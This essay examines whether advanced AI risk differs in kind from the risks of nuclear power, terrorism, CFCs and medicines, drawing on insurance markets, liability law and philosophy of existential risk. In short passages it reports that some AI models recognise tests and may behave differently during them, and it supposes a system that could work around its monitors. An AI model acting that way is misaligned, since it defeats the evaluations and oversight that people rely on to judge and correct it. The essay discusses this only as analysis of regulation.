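A record also has to be very long before it shows that something is rare. If the chance of an accident in one trial is p, the chance of seeing no accident in n trials is

(1 − p)ⁿ

which falls to 5% when n is about 3/p. So n trials without an accident rule out, with 95% confidence, only rates above roughly 3/n. The United States has 94 operating power reactors, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. To show from the record alone that a serious accident happens less than once in 1,000 reactor-years, they would have to run for about 32 years without one. Nuclear engineers don't wait that long. They estimate how often each pump and valve fails, which they can observe, and combine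 the figures into an estimate for the whole plant. Nobody has a parts list for a neural network with a failure rate beside each part, so AI developers cannot yet copy this method.

Meat inspectors assume that a test shows how a hazard will behave outside the test. In European abattoirs, Fry explains, they look for bacteria such as salmonella and examine further if they find a sign of danger. Testing doesn't change how salmonella behaves, but the experiments of 2025 found that some AI models can recognise a test, so they may behave differently during it. Models' abilities are also uneven, so a model that does well on one task may fail at another that looks easier. Medicines have a milder version of the problem. If 3,000 patients take a new drug in trials and none suffers a particular side effect, the formula above rules out only rates higher than one in 1,000. Among ten million later users,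 up to 10,000 could still suffer it. Regulators accept this and ask doctors to report side effects after the drug goes on sale.

Risk management assumes that errors are small enough to learn from, as when a car maker hears of a few faulty airbags and recalls the rest. But one AI model may run in thousands of products, and Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, points out that safety incidents can now spread around the world in hours. At the extreme, a loss of control might leave nobody able to apply the lesson. Nuclear weapons break the same assumption, since no state can learn by trial and error how to fight a nuclear war safely. Makrehchi counts them as a danger that deterrence and treaties have kept governable. That may be too generous, because 81 years without a nuclear war since 1945 are only enough to rule out an annual chance of one above about 4%.

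Fire insurers assume that harm is limited in place and time, since a fire burns some buildings and then goes out. A developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine what it does, cannot recall them, and anyone can copy them. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases once common in refrigerators, also could not be recalled, and they damaged the ozone layer over every country. Chemists proposed this in 1974, about 45 years after CFCs were discovered, and in 1987 governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to limit production, and later to end it. The ozone layer is now slowly recovering, and ending production was enough because CFCs, unlike published weights, cannot be copied.

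Road traffic law assumes that someone identifiable is responsible and can insure, so it requires a car to have a number plate and its owner to buy cover. When an AI agent does damage, a court might look to the developer, the company that adapted the model, or the customer who gave the instruction, and an open model may have no developer within the court's reach. Nuclear accidents raised a similar difficulty, since a reactor's designers, suppliers and operators could blame one another for decades, and Congress solved it by deciding in advance who pays.

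Finally, regulators assume that rules can keep up with the technology. Fry writes that Australia's financial regulator requires an independent compliance check every year and a review of each firm's whole risk framework every three years. The EU's AI Act requires a new assessment when a high-risk system changes substantially, which works if such changes are rare. Regulators keep up with influenza vaccines, whose strains are updated each year to match the virus, because they license the manufacturing process and do not require new full trials each season.

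### Assumptions not yet met and assumptions that cannot be met

All six assumptions therefore have exceptions that societies live with, so why an assumption fails matters more than whether it has exceptions. Sometimes nobody has done the necessary work yet, as when an insurer lacks claims data for a product released last year. The insurer should then collect data and charge a cautious price in the meantime, and this kind of failure is only a difference in degree. A failure supports a difference in kind only if no amount of work would make the assumption true, and even then it doesn't prove one if a substitute for the assumption exists.

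| Assumption | Regime that relies on it | What advanced AI is said to change | Managed technology with the same gap, and its substitute | Position for AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A record gives the probabilities | Life insurance | Models change every few months, and the worst harms have never happened | Nuclear power: engineers combine the failure rates of parts | Not yet met for common harms; cannot be met for the worst |
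| Tests predict behaviour in use | Meat inspection | Models may recognise tests, and their abilities are uneven | Medicines: doctors report side effects after sale | Not yet met; may prove impossible with more capable systems |
| Errors are small enough to learn from | Car recalls | One fault can reach every user, and loss of control may be final | Nuclear weapons: states rely on deterrence and treaties | Met so far; cannot be met for a final loss |
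| Harm stays bounded in place and time | Fire insurance | Nobody can recall published weights | CFCs: governments ended production together | Cannot be met once weights are public |
| Someone identifiable is responsible and can insure | Road traffic law | Several companies and users share in each action | Nuclear power: Congress chose who pays | Not yet met; legislators can decide |
| Rules can keep up | Financial supervision | Abilities change between reviews | Influenza vaccines: regulators license the method | Not yet met |

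A statement by METR illustrates how difficult the classification can be. METR measures the length of a task by the time a skilled person would need to complete it, and a model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR reported in May 2026 that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours, and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

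To find the length at which a model fails half the time, METR needs plenty of tasks around that length. If a model completed six of ten such tasks, its true success rate could plausibly be anything from 26% to 88%. If it completed sixty of a hundred, the range would narrow to between 50% and 70%. METR lacks long tasks. Having one expert complete each of fifty tasks that take a working month, for comparison with the model, would require 8,000 hours, or about $800,000 at $100 an hour. On this evidence, nobody has met the assumption yet, but METR could extend its measurements by paying for longer tasks.

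Comparing models directly with people would eventually become too slow, though. In *When AI builds itself* (2026), Anthropic estimated that horizons double roughly every four months. At that pace, the models' horizon would double while a person completed a single four-month task. Four working months are about 690 hours, 43 times METR's present limit, and the trend would cover that distance in a little under two years. After that, direct comparisons would always be at least one doubling out of date. METR might still be able to measure horizons using projects that people have already finished and kept time records for, or experts' guesses. The same pace would be harder on a regulator with a three-year review cycle, because horizons would double nine times between reviews, a 512-fold increase.

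Better measurement of this kind would still not provide a probability of harm. Makrehchi proposes five tests of whether AI has left the normal pattern of technological change, and one is whether simple trends continue to predict what models can do. If they do, Makrehchi takes this as a sign that AI remains in the normal pattern. A regulator can use such trends to decide when to prepare, but not to estimate how often a more able system will do damage, just as a bank can forecast its growth accurately without knowing how often its traders will defraud it.

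### Beck on uninsurable hazards

People made the same argument about other technologies decades ago. The best-known version is *Risk Society* by the German sociologist Ulrich Beck (1992), first published in German in 1986, the year of the Chernobyl accident. Beck acknowledged that risk was nothing new. Columbus took risks, and nineteenth-century factories injured and poisoned their workers. But those dangers fell on particular people in particular places, and welfare states gradually learned to limit and compensate for them.

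According to Beck, nuclear and chemical hazards cross borders and can harm people born years after an accident. People cannot detect these hazards without instruments, so the public depends on experts who disagree. As further evidence, he wrote that nuclear plants "are not privately insured or insurable". He concluded that the established way of calculating risk breaks down, and that experts who keep using it make the hazards look acceptable when they are not.

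In *Living in the world risk society*, a lecture at the London School of Economics, Beck (2006) argued that the new risks have no fixed location, that nobody can calculate their consequences, and that money cannot make up for them. These features correspond to the assumptions about bounded harm, probabilities and someone who can pay. Following the French philosopher François Ewald, Beck said that when compensation no longer makes sense, precaution takes its place, and decision makers start to act against unproven dangers. His examples were climate change, nuclear waste, financial crises, terrorism and irreversible interventions in human genetics, and he did not consider a technology that adapts to its tests.

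He also used the example of CFCs, rightly saying that their inventors could not have suspected what the coolant would do to the atmosphere. But by the time of the lecture, the Montreal Protocol had been in force for 17 years and was widely considered a success. A hazard that nobody foresaw can therefore still come under control later.

Insurability is the most useful part of Beck's claim because it could be proved false. An insurer who sells a policy stakes money on an estimate of the risk. Fackler likewise treats the availability of cover as a good indicator of whether a risk is known, and gives war damage as an example of a risk that insurers generally refuse to cover. There is now a long history of attempts to insure two of Beck's examples, terrorism and nuclear power.

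### Terrorism insurance after 2001

Before 11 September 2001, American insurers routinely included terrorism in commercial policies at no charge. The attacks cost them about $40 billion. Bougen (2009), in *Governing Alongside the Specter of Risk Society*, followed the debates in Congress over the next six years and compared them with Beck's three features. Fifteen days after the attacks, the industry told a congressional hearing that it would become impossible to offer cover. In October an insurers' representative wrote in testimony to a hearing that the danger was "not quantifiable and therefore not insurable", but when he spoke there he said it was "at this stage" not quantifiable. Bougen could not establish whether the difference arose because legislators, who wanted any federal help to be temporary, had put pressure on the industry, or because the industry really did not know whether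 terrorism could be insured.

The director of New Orleans airport told the same hearing what insurers had offered. Until September the airport had paid $321,000 a year (about $1,070 per million) for $300 million of cover against almost everything, including war and terrorism. On 20 September it could get only a policy that excluded war and terrorism. A short while later an insurer offered $50 million of terrorism cover at $9,000 per million, and a rival then offered the same amount at about $6,000 per million. In the week of the hearing the airport was offered $100 million at $5,730 per million. Within five weeks, and without federal support, terrorism cover had become available again, though it was expensive, and its price had begun to fall.

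Ericson and Doyle (2004), in *Catastrophe risk, insurance and terrorism*, reached a similar view of the industry as a whole. The insurance system compensated the losses of 2001 reasonably well, and insurers rebuilt the market with the government behind them as the ultimate manager of the risk. They thought this challenged many of Beck's contentions. They also found the system fragile. Insurers judge uncertainty with both large profits and large losses in view, and their judgments can make cover disappear or shut some customers out, which adds to the uncertainty that insurance protects people from.

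Beck's supporters can point to what happened next. In 2002 Congress passed the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act as a temporary measure, and it has since renewed the act four times. Insurers must offer businesses terrorism cover, and the Treasury pays part of the insurers' losses after an attack, according to InsureReinsure's *Congress Moves to Extend the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act Until 2034* (2026). When the act briefly lapsed in December 2014, exclusions that insurers had filed in advance took effect at once and made cover effectively unavailable across the country, according to *Crapo Joins Bipartisan Group of Lawmakers to Introduce Legislation*, from Senator Crapo's office. The senator was promoting a renewal, so he had reason to stress the danger of a lapse. Hemenway's *Full Senate Passes Measure to Reauthorize Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop* (2026) reports that the Senate passed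 a further extension by unanimous consent on 28 September 2026. The House had approved its own seven-year extension in June, but the two bills differ on key thresholds, according to Rosanes's *Senate passes TRIA extension as House-Senate differences await resolution* (2026).

The government's terrorism insurance programme was meant to be temporary but has lasted 24 years, which could mean that private insurers cannot bear the risk alone or that they can but prefer not to. The government charges insurers nothing in advance for its promise to cover losses, and Bougen found that terrorism cover became a lucrative business that insurers worked hard to keep. The programme has never had to pay a claim (Congressman Flood's office, *House Passes Congressman Flood's Terrorism Risk Insurance Reauthorization Bill*, 2026), so nobody knows what the promise is worth. Insurers who call a risk uninsurable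 often want somebody else to take it, so their word is weak evidence that nobody could insure it.

### Nuclear liability

Beck's statement about nuclear plants was wrong for the United States when he wrote it. In the 1950s companies hesitated to build reactors because no one knew how much they might owe after an accident. According to the Department of Energy (2021), Congress feared that they would withdraw from the nuclear programme, and in 1957 it passed the Price-Anderson Act to guarantee money for victims and cap the industry's liability.

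The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) describes the current US scheme for nuclear accident liability. Each plant site carries $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, reactor owners pay up to $158 million for each of the 95 reactors in the scheme, which raises up to about $15 billion. A 5% surcharge brings the total available for one accident, including the insurance, to roughly $16.3 billion. Above that the companies owe nothing, and Congress decides whether to pay more. The owners accept all liability to the public and, after a severe radioactive release, give up most of their legal defences, so victims do not have to prove which company was at fault.

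Private insurers therefore do put a price on a reactor accident. In 2025 they charged an average of about $1.1 million a year for the $500 million policy at a site with one reactor, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Unless they expect to lose money, they must think the chance of a full payout is less than about 1 in 450 in any given year. Their only large claim came from Three Mile Island, for which they paid about $71 million.

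Beck was right about accidents above the ceiling. The 2011 Fukushima disaster, which involved three reactors, did more than $90 billion of damage to the public, according to media reports cited by the Congressional Research Service. The American ceiling for a similar accident would be $47.8 billion, and reactor owners could spread their payments over nearly seven years because the law caps what they pay for each reactor annually. Ordinary property policies in the United States exclude nuclear accidents. Critics of the Act call it a subsidy that spares the industry the full cost of its worst accidents, while supporters say that without it victims would wait longer for less certain payments. No insurer sells cover for damage above the ceiling, but Congress has extended the Act to 2065.

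The record since 1986 thus supports only part of Beck's claim. Insurers priced mid-range risks sooner than he expected, sometimes within weeks. For the most extreme risks, governments replaced insurance with a promise of compensation, which has not yet been tested in the United States.

### What insurers have done about AI

For an insurer, the size of a single loss matters less than whether many losses come at once. Suppose 10,000 businesses each have a 1% chance a year of losing $1 million through an AI error. If the errors are independent, the insurer expects 100 claims a year and will almost always receive between 70 and 130, so a reserve of $130 million is enough. Now suppose all 10,000 businesses use the same model, and there is a 1% chance a year of a fault in the model that affects them all. The expected loss is still $100 million a year, but it comes as a $10 billion loss in one year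 out of a hundred. Risk calculated as probability times loss is therefore the same in both cases. An insurer with $1 billion could cover the independent errors, but the shared fault would bankrupt it.

Insurers' behaviour fits this arithmetic. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to sell policies that exclude AI liabilities. Berkley's proposed exclusion applied to any actual or alleged use of AI. AIG said it had no plans to apply its exclusions for the time being. An executive at the insurance broker Aon told the newspaper that insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not a mistake by one AI provider that caused thousands of losses at once. Verisk, which drafts standard wording for much of the American market, also prepared optional generative AI exclusions for general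 liability policies, available from January 2026.

Other insurers sell the cover that these companies want to exclude. Munich Re, a large reinsurer, has insured the performance of AI models since 2018. In 2025 the start-up Armilla launched a policy through Lloyd's of London that pays when a model performs worse than it did at the insurer's first assessment. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which also launched that year, combines insurance for AI agents with a safety standard and audits. These firms depend on the belief that the risk can be measured, so their optimism deserves some caution, but they have to pay if they are wrong.

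Large developers are in a weaker position than their customers. In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had arranged up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks, though one of its sources put the figure much lower. The newspaper also reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were considering using investors' money to settle lawsuits, some of which could cost billions.

Proposals for a state backstop draw on the nuclear precedent. In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), Cristian Trout argued that developers of the most advanced models should bear limited but strict liability for catastrophes, paying whether or not they were careless, and should have to insure against it. He expects insurers to monitor developers and push for better safety practice, as nuclear insurers have done. In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024), he proposed that the government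 cover what private companies cannot and charge developers a fee that rises with the danger of their work. The fee would be based on a survey of experts, including the developers, who would be paid in a way that rewards honest answers. The US government has never charged the nuclear industry such a fee for damage above the industry's liability limit. It is doubtful that a survey can replace a record of past losses, since experts on AI disagree about the chance of catastrophe far more than insurers usually disagree about fires.

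The first year or so of AI exclusions resembles the autumn of 2001, when insurers withdrew and then returned at a higher price. Common AI errors seem to be moving from unknown to known in the way Fackler describes. Losses that a shared model could cause everywhere at once have not made that move. But an exclusion alone does not show that such losses cannot be calculated, since an insurer may exclude a risk from its general policies because it hopes to sell separate cover for it.

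### Whether a repaired regime is the same regime

Every substitute in the table came from a working regime, so a government could try to combine them for AI. It could require reports after release, as for medicines, make developers pay into a common pool, as for reactors, and license the method of producing models rather than each version, as for influenza vaccines. Someone who holds that AI differs only in degree can say that regulators always do this when a technology is hard to regulate.

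But each of those repairs relies on the assumptions it leaves in place. Reports of side effects protect patients because a medicine harms people one at a time and a regulator can take it off the market. Nobody can withdraw published model weights. Reactor owners can promise to pay for one another's accidents because the regulator has a list of owners and one accident leaves most of them solvent. If six leading AI companies set up a pool of $15 billion, each would owe $2.5 billion, which the largest could probably find. But if they had trained their models in similar ways, one fault might strike several of them together, and the companies that owed the money would themselves be in trouble. A government therefore needs to judge the repairs together and ask whether they would still work if several assumptions failed at once. That combination hasn't been tested with any earlier technology.

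Makrehchi proposes a practical test of the existing approach to risk management. It is working if audits, deliberate attempts to make systems misbehave and incident reports reliably reduce harm, and failing if harm grows faster than oversight. The 2026 incident counts aren't enough to apply this test, because regulators would need the rate of harm for a given amount of use, which few companies publish.

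Until then, the answer differs for companies and legislatures. A repaired regime would give a company's safety staff a new job, since they would spend less time on approval before release and more on monitoring systems already released. A legislature would already be familiar with every tool in the regime. By Calo's moderate standard, the combination would still count as exceptional, because it would need a systematic change to law or institutions even though each part was familiar to lawyers. Societies have adapted to this sort of difference in kind several times, and it gives no reason to expect that they will fail with AI.

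Two gaps in the table would support a stronger claim. The first would open if AI systems became better at recognising tests than people are at disguising them, because inspectors would then learn little from any test the system detected. Monitoring in real use might fill that gap if the system could not also work around the monitor. The second is a loss too great for anyone to learn from or pay for. Terrorism insurance depends on the Treasury remaining solvent after an attack, and the Price-Anderson Act leaves damage above its ceiling to Congress, which must still be functioning after the accident.

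## The view that scale alone is enough

Someone could accept that AI fails in familiar ways and that regulators can fix most of their methods, and still call its risk different in kind because the worst outcome is the end of humanity. Philosophers developed this argument during the Cold War in response to nuclear weapons.

The British philosopher Derek Parfit closed his book *Reasons and Persons* (1984) by comparing three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was very much greater than the difference between peace and the 99% war. He believed most people would think the opposite, and a count of deaths supports them. In a world of 8 billion people, the 99% war kills 7.92 billion, and the other war kills only 80 million more. But the Earth will stay habitable for at least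 another billion years, and civilisation began only a few thousand years ago. Survivors of the 99% war might rebuild, while the other war would end everything that could have followed. If all of that possible history lasted a day, Parfit wrote, what has happened so far would take up a fraction of a second.

He expected two groups with very different values to agree with him. Utilitarians would regret the lost happiness of all later generations, and people who care more about science, art and justice would regret the loss of future achievements. McMahan (1986) applied the same consideration to nuclear deterrence, arguing that asking whether it is better to be "red or dead" is too narrow, chiefly because it leaves out what a nuclear war would do to future generations. The argument applies to anything that could kill everyone.

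### A separate class of risk

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) classifies risks by how many people they affect and whether those people can recover. A stolen car is a personal loss that the owner gets over. A genocide can destroy a whole people, and a thinner ozone layer affects everyone but leaves them able to recover. Bostrom called risks that are both global and terminal "existential", and described them as "a different kind of beast". People learned to manage epidemics, car crashes and industrial accidents because these happened many times. Nobody would be left to learn from a terminal catastrophe, so Bostrom thought people had to foresee such dangers and pay to prevent them.

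Bostrom also argued that every country benefits when one of them prevents an extinction, so each is tempted to leave the expense to the others. That was also true of CFCs, and governments still agreed to phase them out. He added that future generations multiply the harm by a factor that depends on how much one discounts later benefits. This makes the loss larger but does not change how a risk manager would handle it. Of the reasons he gave, only his claim about learning could change the way the risk is managed.

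The philosopher Toby Ord (2020), in *The Precipice*, also argued that existential risks require foresight instead of trial and error, and concluded that institutions must ensure that such a catastrophe never happens. He used the Cuban missile crisis to show how close people have come. On 27 October 1962, American warships dropped small depth charges to force the Soviet submarine B-59 to the surface. It carried a nuclear torpedo about as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. The crew had lost radio contact, and some were fainting from the heat and carbon dioxide. The captain ordered the torpedo made ready, and the political officer agreed. On the other three submarines in the group, their agreement would have been enough to fire it. But Vasili Arkhipov, who commanded the flotilla, happened to be aboard B-59, and he refused.

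In *What existential risk can teach us about the coronavirus pandemic* (Axios, 2020), Ord said that COVID-19 was not a plausible existential threat. He added that people mostly learn by trial and error, which works only while they can still feel the sting of their errors.

The missile crisis also counts against the strictest version of his view. Nobody can learn from an extinction, but people can learn from near misses. In 1963, Washington and Moscow set up a direct line so that their leaders could reach each other in an emergency. For people to learn in this way, someone has to notice the near miss, and the full catastrophe has to have similar causes. The B-59 episode did not meet the first condition, since the world heard of it only decades later. With AI, the second condition is harder to meet, because people may learn little from a system they can still stop about one they can't.

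### Counting people who do not exist yet

Parfit's comparison depends on people who may never be born. Bostrom (2012), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, put numbers on them. If a billion people can live on Earth at any time for the next billion years, there is room for at least 10¹⁶ more lives, or ten thousand trillion. Cutting the risk of extinction by a millionth of one percentage point would then save, on average,

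10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸

lives, which is 100 million. Bostrom also gave a far higher estimate, which includes minds running on computers across the reachable universe.

He stated that these figures assume two similar lives are worth twice as much as one, and that a life counts equally whenever it occurs and whether or not the person exists yet. Other assumptions give very different answers. If a planner gives each year 1% less weight than the year before, a billion people living for a billion years count for only about 10¹¹ years of life instead of 10¹⁸, ten million times fewer. A planner who cares only about people already alive would count 8 billion deaths, and Parfit's last step would again be the small one.

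Ord once leaned towards a view like that. According to The New York Review of Books, he admitted that as a younger man he sometimes took comfort in the thought that the destruction of humanity might not be bad at all, since people who never exist cannot suffer. The reviewer accepted that Ord had changed his mind but thought he had not fully explained why people alive today should make sacrifices for people who might never exist. Bostrom mentions one possible answer from the philosopher Robert Adams, who thought people owe some loyalty to the human future as a shared project. Adams's view gives a reason to prevent extinction without adding up lives, but it does not produce a number like 10¹⁶.

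*Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, makes the opposite complaint, that Bostrom set the bar for existential risk unnecessarily high and so put mass suffering that humanity survives in a lesser category. Bostrom's own example is a Nazi-style empire that lasts a decade, which he called extremely horrible but still classified as endurable.

All these disputes are about the size of the loss. They don't affect the claim about learning, because if everyone alive dies, nobody is left to revise the rules, whatever one thinks about future generations. People who argue that scale makes AI risk different in kind therefore have a stronger case if they leave future generations out of it.

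### Ruin

The claim about learning can be expressed mathematically. If the chance of ruin is p each year, the chance of surviving n years is (1 − p)ⁿ. The same formula gives the chance of going n years without an accident, where p is the yearly chance of an accident.

| Yearly chance of ruin | Survive 10 years | Survive 100 years | Survive 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
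| 0.1% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 0.01% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

A risk of 1% a year leaves a 37% chance of surviving a century, while a risk of 0.1% leaves a 90% chance. Any constant yearly risk, however small, brings the chance of survival close to zero if it lasts long enough, so long-term survival requires the yearly risk to keep falling.

A riverside town with a 1% chance of a flood each year has a 37% chance of going a century without one. After a flood, the town can rebuild with its insurance money and raise the dike, which lowers the chance of another. Over many decades and many towns, the losses average out, so an insurer can set premiums based on the average.

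Averages are misleading when the loss is ruin. Suppose a gambler can take the same bet every year, with a 99% chance of increasing his wealth by 10% and a 1% chance of losing everything for good. The bet raises his average wealth by 8.9% a year. After a century, a large crowd of such gamblers would have on average about 5,000 times what they started with, but 63% of them would have nothing and the rest would have almost 14,000 times their stake. A gambler who maximises average wealth takes the bet every year, and if he lives long enough he is practically certain to end up with nothing. Humanity is in the position of one such gambler, so it cannot rely on the average as an investor with a share in every gambler could.

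This still doesn't show that ruin requires a new method. A planner using the ordinary formula will turn the bet down if the loss entered for bankruptcy is large enough, and a regulator can set a stricter limit. So far, ruin differs from other losses only in degree.

The argument gets stronger when someone has to show that a technology meets the limit. Bostrom, drawing on work by Ord and two colleagues, pointed out that the chance of a hidden flaw in a safety analysis may be much greater than the risk it arrives at. Suppose engineers calculate the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion, one analysis in 1,000 has a serious flaw, and a system with a flawed analysis has a one in 1,000 chance of catastrophe. The overall chance is then about

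0.000000001 + (0.001 × 0.001) ≈ 0.000001

or one in a million, a thousand times the calculated figure. If the regulator now demands one in a trillion, the engineers can redo their calculation, but the overall chance falls by only about 0.1%, because nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the analysis is wrong.

Aviation has the same weakness, and accidents reveal its flawed analyses. Boeing's safety assessment of a flight-control system on the 737 MAX was wrong, and regulators grounded the aircraft after two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. Nobody can correct an analysis this way if the first accident leaves no chance to try again. Once the permitted probability of an accident is smaller than the chance that the analysis is mistaken, stricter limits achieve almost nothing. This threshold is the counterpart of k = 1 that the argument from scale needs. Past it, safety has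 to come from other measures, such as independent analyses that don't share a flaw, or a decision not to run the system. Larger potential losses bring a regulator to the threshold sooner because they require smaller probabilities, but where it lies depends on how well people understand the technology.

### Losses that outrank all others

Some people would say that no benefit could justify a risk of extinction, however small. On this view, extinction is worse than any number of ordinary losses.

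The view conflicts with expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk. The theory gives each outcome a number for how good or bad it is, multiplies that number by the outcome's probability, and adds the results. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone whose preferences obey a few axioms will choose as if maximising this sum. Suppose a woman prefers gaining ten dollars to gaining nothing, and gaining nothing to dying. One of the axioms, continuity, requires her to accept some small enough chance of death, perhaps one in a trillion, to gain the ten dollars. Many people would say they would never make such a trade, but they accept a small risk of dying in a crash when they drive across town to save ten dollars on a pair of shoes.

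Someone who ranks extinction above everything else breaks this rule, because no chance of extinction is small enough for them to accept in exchange for other goods. No finite number can then represent the loss, so multiplying probability by loss no longer works and the method has to change. The change has odd consequences. A programme that cut the chance of extinction by one part in 10³⁰ would take priority over a cure for every disease. Almost any decision, such as building a hospital or training more chemists, probably shifts the chance of extinction very slightly in one direction or the other. Ordinary goods would therefore matter only when two options carried exactly the same chance of extinction, which would hardly ever happen.

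The boundary of the special category is also unclear. Wars that leave a million survivors, or ten thousand, or fifty, fall between Parfit's two. If permanent destruction alone outranks every other harm, a tiny change in the survivors' chance of recovery would matter more than the millions of people killed.

Parfit discussed a similar ranking for the value of lives, which he called the Lexical View. It holds that no number of mediocre lives could be worth as much as one blissful life. He thought views of this type were coherent, but more plausible when they compare things in quite different categories, as in Cardinal Newman's view that no amount of pain is as bad as the least sin. It is less obvious that deaths in a war that kills everyone belong in a different category from deaths in a war that kills nearly everyone.

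Bostrom stops short of this position. He recommends a rule he calls "maxipok", which is to maximise the probability of an outcome without existential catastrophe. Applied strictly, the rule would put that probability ahead of everything else, but Bostrom calls it a rule of thumb and says it isn't absolutely valid, since people have other moral aims. He also distinguishes it from maximin, the rule of choosing the option with the best worst case. Nobody can reduce the chance of extinction to zero, so the worst case is always extinction, and maximin would have everyone enjoy the present as if extinction were coming. His estimates of future lives are so large, though, that someone who accepts them and uses ordinary expected-value reasoning will follow nearly the same strange advice as someone who puts preventing extinction ahead of everything else.

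AI companies use similar language when they call some risks "intolerable". At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 of them promised to define thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) advises developers to set such thresholds with a margin of safety and to consider both the likelihood and severity of an outcome. Its list of intolerable risks includes discrimination and misinformation alongside biological weapons. Such a threshold limits the probability of a bad outcome, as aircraft certification does, without treating that outcome as incomparable with other harms.

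### Losses with no upper limit

Economists encountered a related problem when studying climate change. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), Martin Weitzman presented a "dismal theorem", under which the expected loss from a catastrophe can have no upper limit.

The theorem depends on how quickly probabilities fall as losses grow. Suppose a disaster has a one in 10 chance of killing 10 people, a one in 100 chance of killing 100, a one in 1,000 chance of killing 1,000, and so on. Each possibility adds one expected death, so the total keeps growing as the list continues. If the chances are instead one in 100, one in 10,000, one in a million, and so on, falling a hundredfold with each tenfold rise in deaths, the possibilities add 0.1, 0.01, 0.001, and so on, and the total never passes 0.12. A distribution has a fat tail when the chance of extreme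 values falls slowly.

| As deaths rise tenfold, the chance falls | Expected deaths if the worst case kills 1,000 | If the worst case kills 10 billion | If the worst case ends 10¹⁶ lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100-fold | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| 10-fold | 3 | 10 | 16 |
| 5-fold | 14 | 2,046 | 131,070 |

Weitzman explained why predictions may have fat tails even when the quantity being predicted does not. People who don't know how a system works have to estimate its behaviour from limited data, and in Weitzman's analysis their remaining uncertainty about the underlying parameters fattens the tail of their predictions. If a quantity follows a bell curve and its mean and standard deviation are known exactly, the chance that the next measurement will be more than five standard deviations above the mean is about one in 3.5 million. If someone has to estimate both from only ten measurements of the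 same quantity, the chance that the next one will be more than five estimated standard deviations above the estimated mean is roughly one in 2,000.

The theorem also assumes that as people's consumption falls towards zero, each further loss hurts them more and more, without limit. Together with a fat tail, this makes the expected loss infinite. Society should then be willing to pay almost anything to avoid even a remote chance of catastrophe. The climate economist Nordhaus (2010) summarised the theorem as implying that the expected loss is indefinitely large and that economists therefore cannot apply standard tools such as cost-benefit analysis.

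In *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009), a reply to Weitzman, Nordhaus agreed that the choice of distribution matters a great deal in decisions under uncertainty. But he objected that the theorem holds only under limited conditions, which many uncertain situations do not meet. Weitzman answered him in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique*, dated March 2009.

If Weitzman's conditions hold, the old method gives no usable answer and planners need another one. If the tail is thinner or the worst loss has a limit, the expected loss is finite and planners can go back to putting a large number into the old formula. Extinction would seem to set such a limit. But in the bottom row of the table, raising the worst case from 10 billion deaths to 10¹⁶ lost lives increases the expected loss 64-fold, although nothing about the technology has changed. The result depends mostly on how the dispute about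 future people is settled and on a tail that nobody has observed.

The risk of extreme harm is harder to estimate for AI than for the climate. Climate scientists can narrow the range of estimates with temperature records and physical models, but nobody has data on the chance that advanced AI kills a billion people. The theorem gives a reason to distrust any precise figure for AI's expected harm, including the reassuring ones, but it doesn't establish whether the tail for AI is fat.

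### Whether scale sets AI apart

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement signed by many leading researchers and the heads of several AI companies. It called for the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority "alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) reports that Oliver Dowden, then Britain's deputy prime minister, repeated this wording at the United Nations that September. On the signatories' account, AI belongs to a small class of risks, and its scale does not set it apart from the others.

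The class of existential risks is small but not new. Bostrom's 2002 list included nuclear war, engineered viruses, self-replicating nanotechnology and comets. Some people say AI stands out because it is more likely to cause such a catastrophe. Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI in the next hundred years at 1 in 10, more than all other sources together, according to Wikipedia's article on *The Precipice*. Spread evenly over the century, that is about 0.1% a year, which matches the 0.1% row of the table on ruin, or about one in 8 million per hour. European aircraft certifiers would call that hourly rate "remote" and would not accept it for a fault that brings down a single airliner. But Ord's estimate is one philosopher's judgment, and even if it is right, a higher probability is a difference in degree.

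If extinction-scale risk always required a new method, earlier cases should show signs of one, and some do. The builders of the first atomic bomb worried that it might ignite the atmosphere, which Bostrom counts as the first human-made existential risk. They could not test this by trial and error, so physicists calculated whether the reaction could sustain itself and found that it could not. When people later feared that particle accelerators might destroy the planet, physicists could reply that cosmic rays have always produced far more violent collisions without harm. In both cases, well-tested theory or a natural record took the place of experience with accidents. Nuclear weapons themselves had no such substitute, and states have relied on deterrence, treaties and some luck.

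AI developers have no theory from which to calculate what a more capable system will do, and no natural record of such systems. Nuclear war presents the same problem, but particle accelerators do not. The problem is more a lack of knowledge than the scale of the danger, though scale makes that lack matter more. If the danger were smaller, people could build the system, see what goes wrong and correct it.

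Some who argue from scale also apply an existing legal principle to AI. Druzin and colleagues argue that the size of the possible harm obliges states to regulate AI under the precautionary principle. The principle is that lawmakers should not wait for scientific certainty when a harm may be irreversible. They take it from international law, where states have used it mainly for the environment. Druzin signed the 2023 statement, so he is unlikely to be trying to present AI as an ordinary technology.

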